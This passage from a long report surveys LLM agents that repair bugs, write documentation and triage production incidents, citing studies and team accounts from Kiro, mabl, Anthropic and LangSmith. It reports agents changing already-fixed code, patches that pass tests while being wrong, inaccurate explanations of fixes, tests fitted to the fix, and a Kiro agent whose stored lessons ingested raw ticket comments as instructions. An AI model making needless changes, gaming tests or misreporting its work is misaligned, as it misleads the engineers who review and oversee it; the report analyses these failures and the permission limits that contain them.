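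General coding agents can also beat systems designed for one kind of repair. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on 19 security flaws in large Java projects. Claude Code, a general coding agent, fixed 16. The best specialized system, a team of agents running on GPT-5, fixed 13 and used far fewer tokens. For each flaw, the systems started with a crash-triggering input and the code change that had introduced the flaw, which is much more than a debugger usually gets.

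A success rate on one kind of software is a poor guide to the success rate on another. In *LLVM-Bench* (July 2026), every agent tested resolved less than 11 percent of issues in LLVM, a large compiler project.

In agent software, agents using 2025 models fixed 59 percent of small, single-file bugs, while agents using 2024 models fixed under 5 percent of bugs in whole projects. Current models would almost certainly do much better on whole projects, but how much better is not yet known. Neither figure covers faults between agents that run at the same time.

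Success rates also don't measure the damage an agent can do when nothing needs fixing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models 200 bug reports about problems that developers had already solved. The agents changed the code anyway in 35 to 65 percent of cases. When told to reproduce the problem first, they made fewer needless changes, but they also took no action on some bugs that were only partly fixed. A debugger agent that works from an old trace runs the same risk of changing code that has already been fixed.

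### A patch that passes its test and is still wrong

A plausible patch passes the available tests but may still be wrong. Here is a simplified version of the shop's purchasing code, with a test that reproduces the stale read. A stand-in for the model orders cables only when the count is low.

```python
def restock(item):
    count = inventory.read(item)
    quantity = agent.decide(item, count)   # can take a minute
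    supplier.order(item, quantity)

def test_restock():
    inventory.set("brake cable", 40)
    # the stock agent's correction arrives during the decision
    stock_agent.correct_during_decision("brake cable", 4)
    restock("brake cable")
    assert supplier.ordered("brake cable") > 0
```

The purchasing agent reads 40 and orders nothing, so the test fails. A debugger agent might suggest a retry.

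```python
def restock(item):
    for attempt in range(3):
        count = inventory.read(item)
        quantity = agent.decide(item, count)
        if quantity > 0:
            break
    supplier.order(item, quantity)
```

On the second attempt the agent reads 4 and orders cables, so the test passes. But the agent can still act on an outdated count. If the table shows 4 and the stock agent is about to correct it to 40, the ordering agent places an order on its first attempt and the loop ends, so the shop buys cables it doesn't need.

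The retry also makes needless orders more likely. When the shelf is full, the code calls the model up to three times and accepts the first answer that orders something. If the model wrongly orders on 5 percent of calls, the chance of a needless order rises to 14 percent. The test can't reveal this because its stand-in for the model never makes random mistakes.

A better repair checks whether the count has changed before it orders.

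```python
def restock(item):
    while True:
        count, version = inventory.read_with_version(item)
        quantity = agent.decide(item, count)
        if inventory.version(item) == version:
            supplier.order(item, quantity)
            return
```

This passes the same test, and it also handles a count that was too low. It shortens the risky gap from a minute to a few milliseconds. (Closing the gap completely would require the check and the order to happen as one operation, and a real version should also stop after several failed attempts and alert someone.)

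Wrong patches pass the tests often enough to distort success rates. In the first version of the AgentIssue-Bench results, Agentless with GPT-4o produced patches that passed the tests for 18.7 percent of issues, but reviewers judged the patches correct for only 6 percent of issues. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no gap between the two rates.

### When the explanation is wrong too

An engineer who reads a patch will usually also read the agent's explanation of the bug. If the tests pass and the explanation makes sense, the patch looks safe. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) checked whether models that repair a bug also understand it, using 832 bugs from Java projects and the models GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

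Cai and colleagues asked the models for claims about the bug that the researchers could check by running the program, since written explanations are hard to score. Along with a patch, each model had to do one of three things.

- Name the existing tests that expose the bug. The researchers ran the tests on the faulty program to see which ones failed.
- Predict which lines of code run during those tests. A measuring tool recorded which lines did.
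- Write new tests that expose the bug. The researchers ran each new test on the faulty program, on the developers' fixed version and on the model's own version. A valid test had to fail on the first and pass on the second.

Between 21 and 56 percent of the patches passed the developers' tests, depending on the model and the task. The models identified exactly the right set of failing tests for only 23 to 41 percent of bugs. Models whose patches passed generally gave more accurate accounts, but these were still far from reliable. Between 46 and 68 percent of the new tests that came with a passing patch were invalid, depending on the model.

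The models misunderstood the bug less often than that range suggests. About a third of the 185 faulty new tests the researchers examined didn't compile, which shows careless coding more than a false belief about the bug. Other tests were better evidence of misunderstanding. In one case, the faulty code gave the wrong answer when it compared an object with itself, but the model's test compared only missing values. The code already handled those correctly, so the test passed with or without the fix.

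Cai and colleagues also had people compare 812 of the patches with the developers' fixes. The reviewers judged 590 wrong, although about 97 of those had passed every test. The other 222 were right and had also passed, so roughly 30 percent of the passing patches in the sample were wrong. In one case, a copying function crashed on an empty list. The patch added a special case for empty lists, whereas the developers had replaced the faulty copying method. The 30 percent figure is approximate because some patches appear in the sample more than once and reviewers may have judged a valid alternative to the developers' fix wrong.

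The models in this study couldn't run code. A debugger agent that can run tests could check many of its own claims and should include the results in its reports. The bugs came from conventional software, so the study didn't measure how well models explain faults between concurrent agents. Those explanations are probably harder to get right, since the models already had trouble predicting which branch of a single program would run.

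### A test with every fix

Google asks Passerine, its agent for repairing bugs in internal code, to submit a bug-reproducing test with each patch. Such a test fails on the old code and passes on the new. A person reviews each patch before it goes in. Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* that code owners, the engineers responsible for a part of the codebase, strongly preferred patches that came with a test. The code owners said it gave them more confidence in the fix and helped the patch meet internal coding standards. Google's developers often write such tests themselves, and 39 percent of their patches for one common type of crash included a change to the tests.

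Cheng and colleagues tried several sets of instructions with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 120 human-reported bugs, with 20 runs per bug. The agent had to write only a fix in some runs and only a test in others. In the rest, it had to write both, with the test first, the test last or in either order. The researchers counted a fix as plausible if it passed the developers' own test, which the agent never saw.

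Asking the agent for both a fix and tests didn't reduce the number of bugs with at least one plausible fix. Letting the agent choose which to write first worked best overall. The tests also helped identify which fixes to trust.

| Patches from runs with no set order | Share with a plausible fix |
|---|---|
| All patches | 18% |
| No test included | 14% |
| Test included, whether or not it works | 24% |
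| Test fails on the old code and passes on the new | 44% |
| Test also passes on the developers' fix | 77% |

A team can check the 44 percent condition before anyone has written a correct fix. The 77 percent condition requires the developers' fix, so it shows only what better tests could achieve. An agent that understands a bug is more likely to get both the test and the fix right, so these figures don't mean that writing a test improves the fix. The test mainly helps to sort good patches from bad ones.

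A team that accepted only fixes with a test that failed before and passed after would discard most of its plausible fixes, since only 41 percent came with one. Cheng and colleagues therefore prefer a softer rule. Their software groups identical fixes, chooses the largest group, and takes a version with a test if there is one. This doubled the share of selected patches in which both the fix and the test were plausible, from 8 to 16 percent. The share with a plausible fix hardly changed, rising from 30 to 31 percent. About seven in ten of the patches that would have reached a reviewer still failed the developers' test.

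Many runs ended without a test, often because the agent had written one, used it to check the fix and then deleted it as temporary work. Clearer instructions might prevent this. In other runs, the agent fitted the fix to its own incomplete test.

The retry patch for the brake cables would meet Google's condition because its test fails on the old code and passes on the new. To catch the mistake, someone has to add a test for the opposite case, in which the table says 4 and the stock agent corrects it to 40 during the decision. With a stand-in for the model and a fixed order of events, each test gives the same result every time, so one run of each is enough to check the logic. The team would then need repeated runs with the real model, on both the old and new code, to measure how often the shop places the right order.

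## Agents that write documentation for a codebase

Before a human engineer or a debugger agent can fix a bug, they have to know what the program was supposed to do. Suppose the bicycle shop is down to 4 brake cables and the purchasing agent orders none. That is a fault if the shop wants to keep selling cables, but correct if it plans to stop, and the trace looks the same either way. The need to know what was intended may explain why AgentRx's rules helped most on the retail runs, the only ones with a written policy.

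Many codebases are largely undocumented. *DocAgent* (Yang, Simoulin and colleagues, 2025) examined 164 popular Python projects started in early 2025 and found documentation for only 27 percent of their functions, methods and classes. The count isn't limited to agent systems, but those are probably no better documented. They change quickly, and much of their behavior depends on prompts and model settings, which a team can change without touching any documented function.

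A documentation agent can fill in what the code does. Working out what it was meant to do is much harder.

### How the pipeline works

A large codebase doesn't fit into one prompt, and it is hard to explain a function without knowing what the functions it calls do. DocAgent, which Yang and colleagues built at Meta, addresses both problems by documenting code in a particular order.

1. Parse the code. Conventional software, with no language model, finds every function, method and class.
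2. Build a dependency graph. The software draws an arrow from each part of the code to every other part it relies on, such as a function it calls.
3. Sort the parts. Those that depend on nothing come first, and each of the others comes after everything it depends on. If two functions call each other, neither can go first, so the software treats them as one unit.
4. Write. One agent decides what background it needs, a second looks it up, and a third drafts the description.
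5. Verify and revise. A fourth agent approves the draft or sends it back with comments.

DocAgent's agents describe everything a function calls before they describe the function itself, so they can read those short descriptions instead of following a long chain of code. When DocAgent went through 50 parts in random order, its descriptions referred more often to things that didn't exist. With GPT-4o mini, the share of references that were real fell from 94.6 to 86.8 percent.

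*Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) introduced MemDocAgent, which keeps this order but gives the whole job to a single agent with a shared memory. Earlier systems handled each part separately, and about 13 percent of the related pairs of documents they produced contradicted each other, as rated by a model. MemDocAgent also covers more levels than they did, describing each directory and then the whole repository after the functions and classes.

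To verify a draft, the agent first scores it for accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. The software then splits the draft into single claims, and another model checks whether any of them contradicts what the memory holds about related code. This comparison uses only documents that scored well, so that an early mistake is less likely to spread. If the combined score is too low, the agent revises the draft up to twice and then saves the best version. About 64 percent of function and class descriptions passed on the first attempt.

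The second check compares documents with other documents, so it can't catch an error that they share.

### Three functions from the shop

Here is the faulty purchasing code again, split into three functions.

```python
def read_count(item):
    return inventory.read(item)

def choose_quantity(item):
    count = read_count(item)
    return agent.decide(item, count)   # can take a minute

def restock(item):
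    quantity = choose_quantity(item)
    supplier.order(item, quantity)
```

In the graph, `restock` points to `choose_quantity`, which points to `read_count`. A documentation agent would therefore start with `read_count` and might write "Returns the number of units listed in the inventory table." For `choose_quantity`, it might write "Reads the count once, then asks the model how many units to order, which can take a minute."

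Its first draft for `restock` might be "Orders stock according to the current count." The count may be a minute old by then, so "current" could be wrong. The contradiction check could flag the conflict with the description of `choose_quantity`, and the agent could revise the draft to "Orders the quantity that `choose_quantity` returns. The count behind it may be a minute old, and `restock` doesn't check it again."

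That last sentence would make the stale read much easier for a debugger agent to find. But the three functions don't show whether the developers forgot the check or left it out on purpose, at a time when nothing else changed the table.

They also don't show that the stock agent may correct the table during that minute. The arrows in the graph stand for calls, imports and similar links in the code. The graph would connect both agents to the inventory code they use, but it wouldn't show that they run at the same time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis reveals little about how a program behaves when it runs. Their evaluation and MemDocAgent's measure how well the documentation matches the code, not whether it helps anyone find a fault between concurrent agents.

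### How good the documentation is

Bae and colleagues compared MemDocAgent with five other systems on 20 Python repositories. RepoAgent and DocAgent describe individual functions and classes. DeepWiki, a commercial product, and the system from *CodeWiki* (2025) describe larger parts of a codebase. Claude Code has a command that writes one overview of the repository.

A model judge estimates the share of a document's claims that the code supports and the share of its content that is about the code. The truthfulness score is the product of the two. For helpfulness, the judge rates each section on a five-point scale, which the researchers convert to a score with a maximum of 1.

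| System | Documents | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAgent | 3,650 | 0.850 | 0.449 |
| DocAgent | 3,198 | 0.831 | 0.671 |
| CodeWiki | 80 | 0.653 | 0.708 |
| DeepWiki | 404 | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| Claude Code | 20 | 0.734 | 0.696 |
| MemDocAgent | 3,323 | 0.952 | 0.800 |

DeepWiki and Claude Code ran on their own models, and the other four ran on GPT-5-mini. The averages also mix very different documents, and a ten-line function is easier to describe accurately than a whole repository. Comparing scores within each level is fairer, and MemDocAgent still leads. On repository overviews, for example, its truthfulness was 0.959, against 0.708 for CodeWiki.

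I would trust the ranking more than the size of the gaps.

The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model the researchers chose because it had written none of the documents and so wouldn't favor its own work. But MemDocAgent revises its drafts for accuracy and helpfulness, which the judge also grades, so part of its lead may come from writing in a way that models rate highly. CodeDoc, the system in *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses a single set of criteria for both writing and grading. Its judge's scores matched human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

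The third measure, sufficiency, relies on tests instead of a judge's opinion. The researchers delete the bodies of 564 functions and keep their names and inputs. A model then rewrites each function from the documentation, and the project's tests check whether it works. With documentation that MemDocAgent wrote using a small open model, Qwen3-Coder, the rewritten functions passed 46 percent of the time on the first try. Without the contradiction check, they passed 28 percent of the time.

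Documentation scores well on sufficiency when it restates the code in detail, including its bugs. The revised description of `restock` would score well because a model could use it to rewrite the function with the same check missing. Sufficiency and truthfulness both measure how well a document matches the code, but a debugger also needs to know where the code doesn't do what the shop wants.

### What recovered design documents leave out

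*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a program's design a model can reconstruct from its code. The models received a dependency graph of each repository and files such as the README, but not the full source code. They wrote three documents: what the software's users and owners wanted, the requirements, and the architecture.

A coding agent then rebuilt 29 Python libraries from scratch. It had only the first document in half of the runs and all three in the other half. In every run, it also had 30 percent of the original tests and a list of the names those tests needed. The researchers used the remaining tests to grade the rebuilt libraries.

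The rebuilt libraries passed 35.8 percent of the hidden tests when the agent had all three documents and 33.7 percent when it had only the first, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra documents did help the agent divide the code into modules (the files that make up a library) more as the developers had. A score that falls when the agent leaves out original modules or adds new ones rose from 0.54 to 0.63. About 69 percent of the runs used up their allowance of 1,000 steps, so a stronger agent might have made better use of the documents.

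The reasons behind a design are harder to recover. Sas and colleagues state that nobody can recover the original intent from the code, so they judged the first document only by whether the code supported it. A model judge also gave low ratings to requirements about qualities such as speed and security. For the best of the three models, these averaged 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for requirements about what the software does. The researchers think this is probably because dependency graphs and build files rarely specify targets for these qualities.

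For example, a team may require the inventory count to be less than five seconds old when an order goes out. A documentation agent can't find that rule in the code if nobody put it there. It may even record the bug as a requirement by writing that `restock` should use the count from the start of the decision. A debugger agent that trusts this document will conclude that the code works as intended.

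One precaution is to separate what the code proves from what the agent guessed. In *Reversa*, de Macedo and da Costa (2026) describe a system that links each claim to evidence in the code and marks it as confirmed, inferred or a gap for a person to fill. They tried it on a cash-machine program that they were moving from COBOL, an old programming language, to Go. It produced 517 claims and 10 gaps. An engineer could fill 10 gaps, but having so few is reassuring only if the other claims are right. The study ended before anyone checked whether the new program behaved like the old one.

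### Wrong documentation can be worse than none

De Macedo and da Costa mark uncertain claims partly because Macke and Doyle found that incorrect documentation harms a model's understanding of code more than missing documentation does. In Macke and Doyle's experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote tests for each of 164 short functions, which required them to predict the function's output.

When the functions had no comments, 78.5 percent of GPT-4's tests were right. Adding the correct comments made no significant difference. Adding comments from a different function lowered GPT-4's figure to 68.1 percent and GPT-3.5's from 44.7 to 22.1 percent.

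These models are old, and a current one would probably notice that a comment belongs to another function. Real documentation errors are harder to spot, because they are usually plausible and often used to be true. If the shop's documentation stated that `restock` rereads the count before ordering, a debugger agent might rule out a stale read without checking the code. With no documentation, it would have to read the function, which is only a few lines long.

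Precise documentation can still help. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) presents a system that tries to describe a function's behavior accurately and completely. A model predicted functions' outputs 12.8 to 24.5 percent more accurately with this system's documentation than with documentation written by humans or by a simpler generator.

### When documentation changes what agents do

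Teams have good reason to let an agent write documentation while keeping it away from code, because an ordinary comment doesn't run. If the comment is wrong, the program still behaves the same way, and someone can delete the comment later. It can only do harm by misleading a reader, but that can be serious when the reader is another agent that follows instructions.

Many repositories now contain a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents load at the start of every session. It typically describes the project and sets rules for working on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether such files help, using four models on 138 tasks from 12 repositories. Files written by developers raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points and files written by a model lowered it by about 2, but neither change was statistically significant.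 The model-written files also increased costs by about 23 percent.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect in 288 runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In the failures that came closest to passing, the agents usually had the facts they needed but implemented the change badly. With only 17 tasks, though, the study would have had more than a 40% chance of missing even a 30-point improvement.

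Instruction files evidently change how agents work, even when they don't change how many tests the agents pass. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. One of Khatri's repositories had a file warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt with that file in its prompt, compared with 3.7 times without it.

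Outdated instructions can also lead agents to write code that is more prone to errors. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an outdated rule called for storing amounts of money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. The existing code avoided those errors by counting whole cents, but the agents followed the rule anyway.

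Documentation can affect behavior even more directly inside an agent system. Some frameworks, including LangChain, can send a function's documentation to the model as a tool description. Suppose a documentation agent adds "Safe to call again if unsure" to the description of the shop's ordering tool. The purchasing agent might then place an order twice, even though nobody has changed the program's logic.

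A documentation agent that can edit such text can therefore make a kind of repair, which can undermine a team's decision to limit its debugger to giving advice. The debugger might recommend a new rule, the documentation agent might add it to the instruction file, and coding agents might then follow it, without any person deciding to make the change. The same risk applies to other stored guidance that agents follow, such as the playbooks and lesson store of the team behind Kiro, an Amazon coding tool.

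It makes more sense to set permissions by who reads a text than by whether it counts as documentation. Explanations meant for people may need only a light review. Instruction files, tool descriptions and anything else agents load automatically should go through the same approval and repeated test runs as prompt changes. The division isn't perfect, because a coding agent can also open the files meant for people.

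### Keeping documentation tied to the code

Accurate documentation can become wrong when the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* cites a check of 356 public repositories, 23 percent of which had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. In OpenAI's Codex repository, an instruction to update a document remained for 24 days after developers deleted that document.

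Software can find many of these errors without a language model. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) uses a script that extracts every file path from an instruction file and finds those that used to exist but no longer do. Two coding agents then checked whether the file still presented each old path as current.

A script like this can't catch a sentence that has become false if every name in it is still valid. If the shop adds a version check to `restock`, the statement that `restock` doesn't recheck the count becomes false, but the function still exists. DocAgent's measure of truthfulness has the same weakness, because it checks only whether the things a description mentions exist.

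Linking each statement to the lines of code that support it would let software flag the statement for review when those lines, or any code they depend on, change. For example, if the team switched to a model that answers in two seconds, the description of `restock` would be out of date even though `restock` itself had not changed. MemDocAgent already stores each function's source code and dependencies with its description, so it has much of the information needed for this check.

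Adding links to existing documentation is less reliable. *RepoSummary* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) matched descriptions of features to the files that implement them in three Java projects. It found only 53 percent of the correct links, up from 30 percent for an earlier system. In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025), models' explanations of how a passage related to a piece of code were at least partly correct more than 97 percent of the time, but they often left out important details. It is probably easier for a documentation agent to record its sources as it writes.

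The agent can also make a stale read itself. MemDocAgent typically takes more than a thousand steps to document a repository. If coding agents merge changes during that time, it may describe `read_count` from one version and `restock` from another. The agent can avoid this by working from a fixed copy of the code. If it also records that copy's version number, a debugger can see what has changed since.

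Tools such as the one in *DocPrism* (2025) look for places where documentation and code conflict and explain the difference, but someone still has to decide which is right. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* proposes a standing instruction for coding agents to follow the conventions in the existing code. That is sensible for an agent adding a feature, but a poor default for a debugger, because the conflict may be the bug. The code needs to change if the shop's owner wrote that every order must use a fresh count, but the documentation needs to change if an agent wrote that sentence after misreading the code. A debugger can tell these cases apart only if the documentation records who wrote each statement and what they based it on.

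## How far working teams let their diagnostic agents go

The agent that handles production alarms for Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, diagnoses failures and updates documents that later investigations rely on. It can read logs and settings across the service but can't change the running service. Somarouthu described this arrangement in August 2026 in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, and several other teams have published similar accounts. Most of these teams let an agent write a fix and have a person approve it, but they disagree about smaller powers, such as closing a ticket. The teams report their own figures, and some sell the tools they describe.

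### From an alarm to a diagnosis

Somarouthu's team runs the service that carries chat requests from Kiro's apps to the language models that answer them. Each model has its own alarms for availability, slow replies and so on. The agent is debugging an ordinary service, though one that does many things at once, rather than a team of agents.

When an alarm goes off, someone has to triage it to work out whether the problem is real, what broke and whom it affects. An apparent dip in availability might come from a capacity shortage, fraud, a bad release or a badly tuned alarm. The evidence for each may be in a different log and account, with a different query language.

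When an alarm fires, monitoring software opens a ticket. A program called a dispatcher watches the ticket queues and starts a separate, unattended agent session for each ticket. The agent investigates and posts its diagnosis on the ticket, linking every claim to the query that produced it. The engineer on call reads the diagnosis and decides what to do.

The agent is the command-line version of Kiro that Amazon sells to customers, plus text files and connections to the team's tools. The most important files are 107 playbooks, each with instructions for one kind of situation. The agent's prompt contains only an index of them, and the agent opens a playbook when a ticket matches it. Somarouthu writes that putting everything in the prompt stops working at about the tenth playbook, because instructions for other alarms take up the space. The agent can also search a separate archive of hundreds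 of summaries of past investigations.

The strongest available model leads the investigation, and cheaper models do much of the searching. When the evidence is ambiguous, the agent asks models from three providers the same question at once and gathers more evidence if they disagree. This is a sensible use of extra models, since in the catalogue-service experiments a second model with no independent evidence caught few errors. Agreement among the three is less informative than disagreement, because they may all make the same mistake.

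### Two investigations

At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm reported that one model's replies were stalling partway through. The agent's diagnosis was on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The agent had found that customers were affected, ruled out several explanations and narrowed the problem to two possible causes, a production bug or the way the service was scaling its capacity. It also recommended a next step. The engineer only had to read this and type one sentence, either to escalate the problem or to have the bug dealt with. Somarouthu doesn't say which the engineer chose, or whether the diagnosis was right.

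The speed was typical. The agent completes about 250 investigations a month without help, and the median one takes 13.6 minutes. It costs as much per month as nine of Kiro's most expensive subscriptions.

The agent had done more impressive work a week earlier, when an alarm on another new model looked like a capacity shortage affecting the whole model. It used request IDs to look up where each failed request had gone, and found that 96.5 percent of the errors came from two serving cells, which are isolated parts of the service that each handle some of the traffic. A general shortage should have affected the other cells too. The agent next suspected that the cells had unequal quotas. Checking this with read-only access exposed a hidden bug in another system that the service depends on.

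(Somarouthu writes that the remaining cells had no errors at all, which leaves 3.5 percent unexplained. Perhaps the agent couldn't match those errors to a cell.)

An engineer could have done the same analysis, but probably not across dozens of accounts in the middle of a weekend night. Still, the team chose to publish these two cases, and Somarouthu gives no overall accuracy rate. The closest figure is hundreds of stored corrections over thousands of completed runs, which isn't an error rate because engineers may miss mistakes and one correction may cover several.

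### What the Kiro agent may change

The agent's tool calls are 96.9 percent read-only. The rest include posting on tickets and drafting code changes. The percentage describes the agent's work better than its risk, since one bad write can matter more than a thousand harmless reads.

Two kinds of limit apply to the agent, the first of which is technical. Unattended sessions get read-only access by default, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. Each session also gets its own credentials, which cover only the task the agent declared at the start. Somarouthu's reason is that security has to come from the infrastructure and not only from prompts, so that a model that misreads its instructions still can't restart a server.

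The other limits are written rules in a file that the agent loads at the start of a session. In one week, the team had to tell the agent to stop asking for permission to draft a code change, because the review of the change is the approval. That same week, it also had to tell the agent never to close a ticket or change its severity. Somarouthu doesn't explain that ban, but a likely reason is that both actions affect whether anyone checks the agent's work. If the agent wrongly closes a ticket, the engineer may never read the diagnosis.

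The team has also restricted what the agent posts. Early versions posted all their working in threads that customers could see. The posts were accurate but too long, so the agent now posts a short summary there and keeps the details in a work log.

The agent started at "explain" on the five-level scale of authority and is moving to "propose". It increasingly drafts fixes and new alarm thresholds, and a person has to review each one. The team gives it more freedom with documents. People review the playbooks it drafts after an unfamiliar incident, but it also patches documentation that misled it, and Somarouthu mentions no review of those patches.

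In the worst failure Somarouthu reports, the agent treated raw ticket comments as operating advice. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to the prompt of every later session. The software that captured these corrections used to save whatever text was pending when a session ended. If something interrupted the session, that text could be a raw ticket comment, which the software stored word for word.

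Read-only credentials could not have prevented this, because the bad text changed what the agent did next, not the service itself. The team now checks each entry's format before saving it, and a nightly job prunes the store. The format check should stop raw comments, but it would still let through a neatly written lesson that is wrong. In a separate incident, one outdated line in a reference document spread into several tickets before a person noticed.

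### Better at what happened than at why

mabl, a software-testing company, has published the clearest figures on how a diagnostic agent's accuracy varies. One of its agents writes tests for customers' web applications. Another reads the finished sessions, including every message, tool call and page snapshot, and reports what went wrong. The reviewing agent can't see the code.

According to mabl, the reviewer describes symptoms correctly almost 100 percent of the time, quoting real error messages and pointing to the right place in the session. It explains the cause correctly about 75 to 80 percent of the time. mabl doesn't explain how it measured this, so the numbers are best read as an engineer's estimate from thousands of sessions. Each session belongs to one test-writing agent, so the numbers don't cover faults between agents that run at the same time.

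On its first overnight run, the pipeline sorted 82 sessions into four groups of similar failures. If it suggested one cause for each group, and each cause independently had a 20 to 25 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be between 59 and 68 percent.

mabl therefore treats each cause as a lead. A second agent, which runs on Claude and can read the code, has to confirm or reject it before any agent writes a fix. In one case, the reviewer reported that the test-writing agent kept trying to delete a step and that the delete operation was failing on the server. The investigating agent found that the deletion had worked. The step was gone by message 463 of the session, but at message 467 a replay meant to validate the test put it back. A fix based on the first explanation would have changed how the system retries deletions and left the real bug in place.

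The reviewer's overall scores did not help mabl find the worst bugs. The session with mabl's most expensive defect scored 95 out of 100 because the test-writing agent had worked around the problem so well. mabl now judges severity by how many sessions a fault affects and how much effort it wastes.

Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Claude running at Anthropic, describes a similar split in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, calling language models superhuman at collecting evidence during an incident but not trusting them to explain it. The system is again an ordinary service, the one that runs Claude.

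The best example of collecting evidence comes from New Year's Eve, when one Claude model began returning internal errors and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Claude found the failing image-processing code, which had been live for weeks without trouble. It then read some of the failing requests and saw that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts had begun sending such requests at roughly the same time. Claude looked for accounts created in the same way and found around 4,000, most of which had not yet sent anything. It concluded that the errors were a side effect of fraud. Without that finding, Palcuie would have filed a bug for another team and not called in the people who deal with account abuse.

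Palcuie's example of a bad explanation involves a cache. To produce each new token, a model needs intermediate results from all the earlier ones, which the servers keep to avoid computing them again. If the servers lose this cache, they have to process whole prompts again. On Palcuie's graph, requests to process prompts roughly double when the errors appear. The extra requests were a result of the fault, but every time Palcuie showed Claude this pattern, it took them for the cause and answered that demand had risen and the service needed more servers.

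Palcuie corrected this mistake six or seven times. Adding a note to Claude's instruction file fixes that one case, but Claude still confuses correlation with cause in others. A new engineer would probably believe the capacity explanation, since the graph seems to support it.

In the second Kiro investigation, the agent began with the same kind of explanation and rejected it. It had data that could distinguish a general shortage from a local fault, and a rule to test competing explanations before stating a conclusion. Somarouthu writes that this rule helped more than any model upgrade. For the cache fault, a useful test might be to count the messages arriving from users, because losing a cache doesn't make people write more, although some may retry. So part of the weakness that Palcuie describes may come from what the agent is asked to check. Palcuie was also speaking in March 2026, about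 models that newer ones have since overtaken.

Palcuie also suggests that if Claude identifies a recent release as a possible cause and the release is easy to undo, the engineer can undo it and see whether the errors stop. This is often the right thing to do during an incident, because restoring the service matters more than explaining the fault. It is less reliable as a test of the diagnosis. In the cache incidents, requests and errors rose and then fell together, so an engineer who undid an unrelated release at the right moment would have seemed to fix the problem.

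Anthropic's engineers still decide what to do and do it themselves. Claude also drafts their incident reports, but it tends to name a single cause when several usually contributed. It lacks background, such as why nobody ever tested the backup database. The team tells it to mark anything uncertain, and a report isn't official until a person has resolved every mark. Palcuie worries about what engineers will learn if they only approve Claude's suggestions, since people get good at handling incidents largely by working through the easier ones.

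### How a proposed fix reaches the code

At mabl, once the investigating agent has confirmed a cause, another agent writes a fix and a test. Up to six simulated reviewers then examine the change, each checking something different, such as security or whether the change is needed. The pipeline runs the fixed code in a real copy of the test-writing agent and opens a pull request. People start each batch, settle occasional policy questions, and review and merge the pull requests. The first overnight run produced eight.

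The simulated reviewers are useful but keep reviewing for too long. Two of them found a mistake in a fix that one of mabl's engineers had written by hand. On another pull request, the machine reviewer went through nine rounds and eventually tried to redesign part of the code for an extremely unlikely case. After three rounds on the same theme, the system must now weigh the remaining risk, write down what it has left undone and stop.

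mabl doesn't report how many of its fixes work, and it acknowledges that it has yet to show that a type of failure becomes rarer after a fix goes live.

LangSmith Engine does a similar job for other companies' agents. According to LangChain, which makes it, the agent scans customers' traces on a schedule for errors, unusual behavior, poor ratings, and wrong answers in traces that seem normal. It groups similar failures into one issue and looks for the cause in the traces and, if the customer allows it, in the code. It then drafts a change to the code or a prompt.

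In *Introducing LangSmith Engine*, Tannyhill (2026) describes an invented customer-support agent that tries to cancel subscriptions when people only want to know their options. Nothing crashes, and replies arrive at the normal speed. Engine groups the bad conversations, finds that the description of the cancellation tool is ambiguous, and proposes new wording. The example shows that a few words in a tool description can determine whether an agent cancels someone's account.

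LangChain says that Engine never merges its own changes. On GitHub, Engine can read the repositories a customer selects and open pull requests from branches it creates. On GitLab, it works through an account whose role the customer controls, so a careful customer would choose one that can't merge into the main branch.

Engine also learns from what people do with its reports. If someone marks an issue as wrongly flagged, Engine writes a general rule and uses it in later scans. It can gradually lower the priority of that kind of issue but never hides it completely, and users can read and edit the rules. This is safer than the lesson store that Kiro's team started with, because only deliberate actions count. But closing an issue also lowers the priority of similar ones, even if an engineer closed it just to shorten the list.

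*New in LangSmith Engine* (Saltzgaber and Tannyhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Engine had scanned more than 60 million traces and found over 20,000 issues. It doesn't report how many of those issues were real or how many fixes customers merged. Engine did not yet run its proposed fixes against test examples, so customers had to find out for themselves whether a fix worked. LangChain planned to add this testing. Tannyhill expects well-understood kinds of issues to eventually be resolved without human review.

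Other teams stop at the same point. At LaunchDarkly, three agents respond to an alert from an ordinary service or release pipeline by opening a pull request and tagging the on-call engineer. One agent has to approve another's plan before the fix is written. AWS publishes instructions for a similar setup in which merging the pull request automatically starts the deployment, so the developer who merges it is also deciding to put it into production.

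An agent can be useful with less authority than this. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* describes an Amazon system that guides a human operator through the written procedure for an incident and afterwards suggests improvements to the procedure. The study covered 232 production incidents over 17 weeks.

### What runs without a person at Creao

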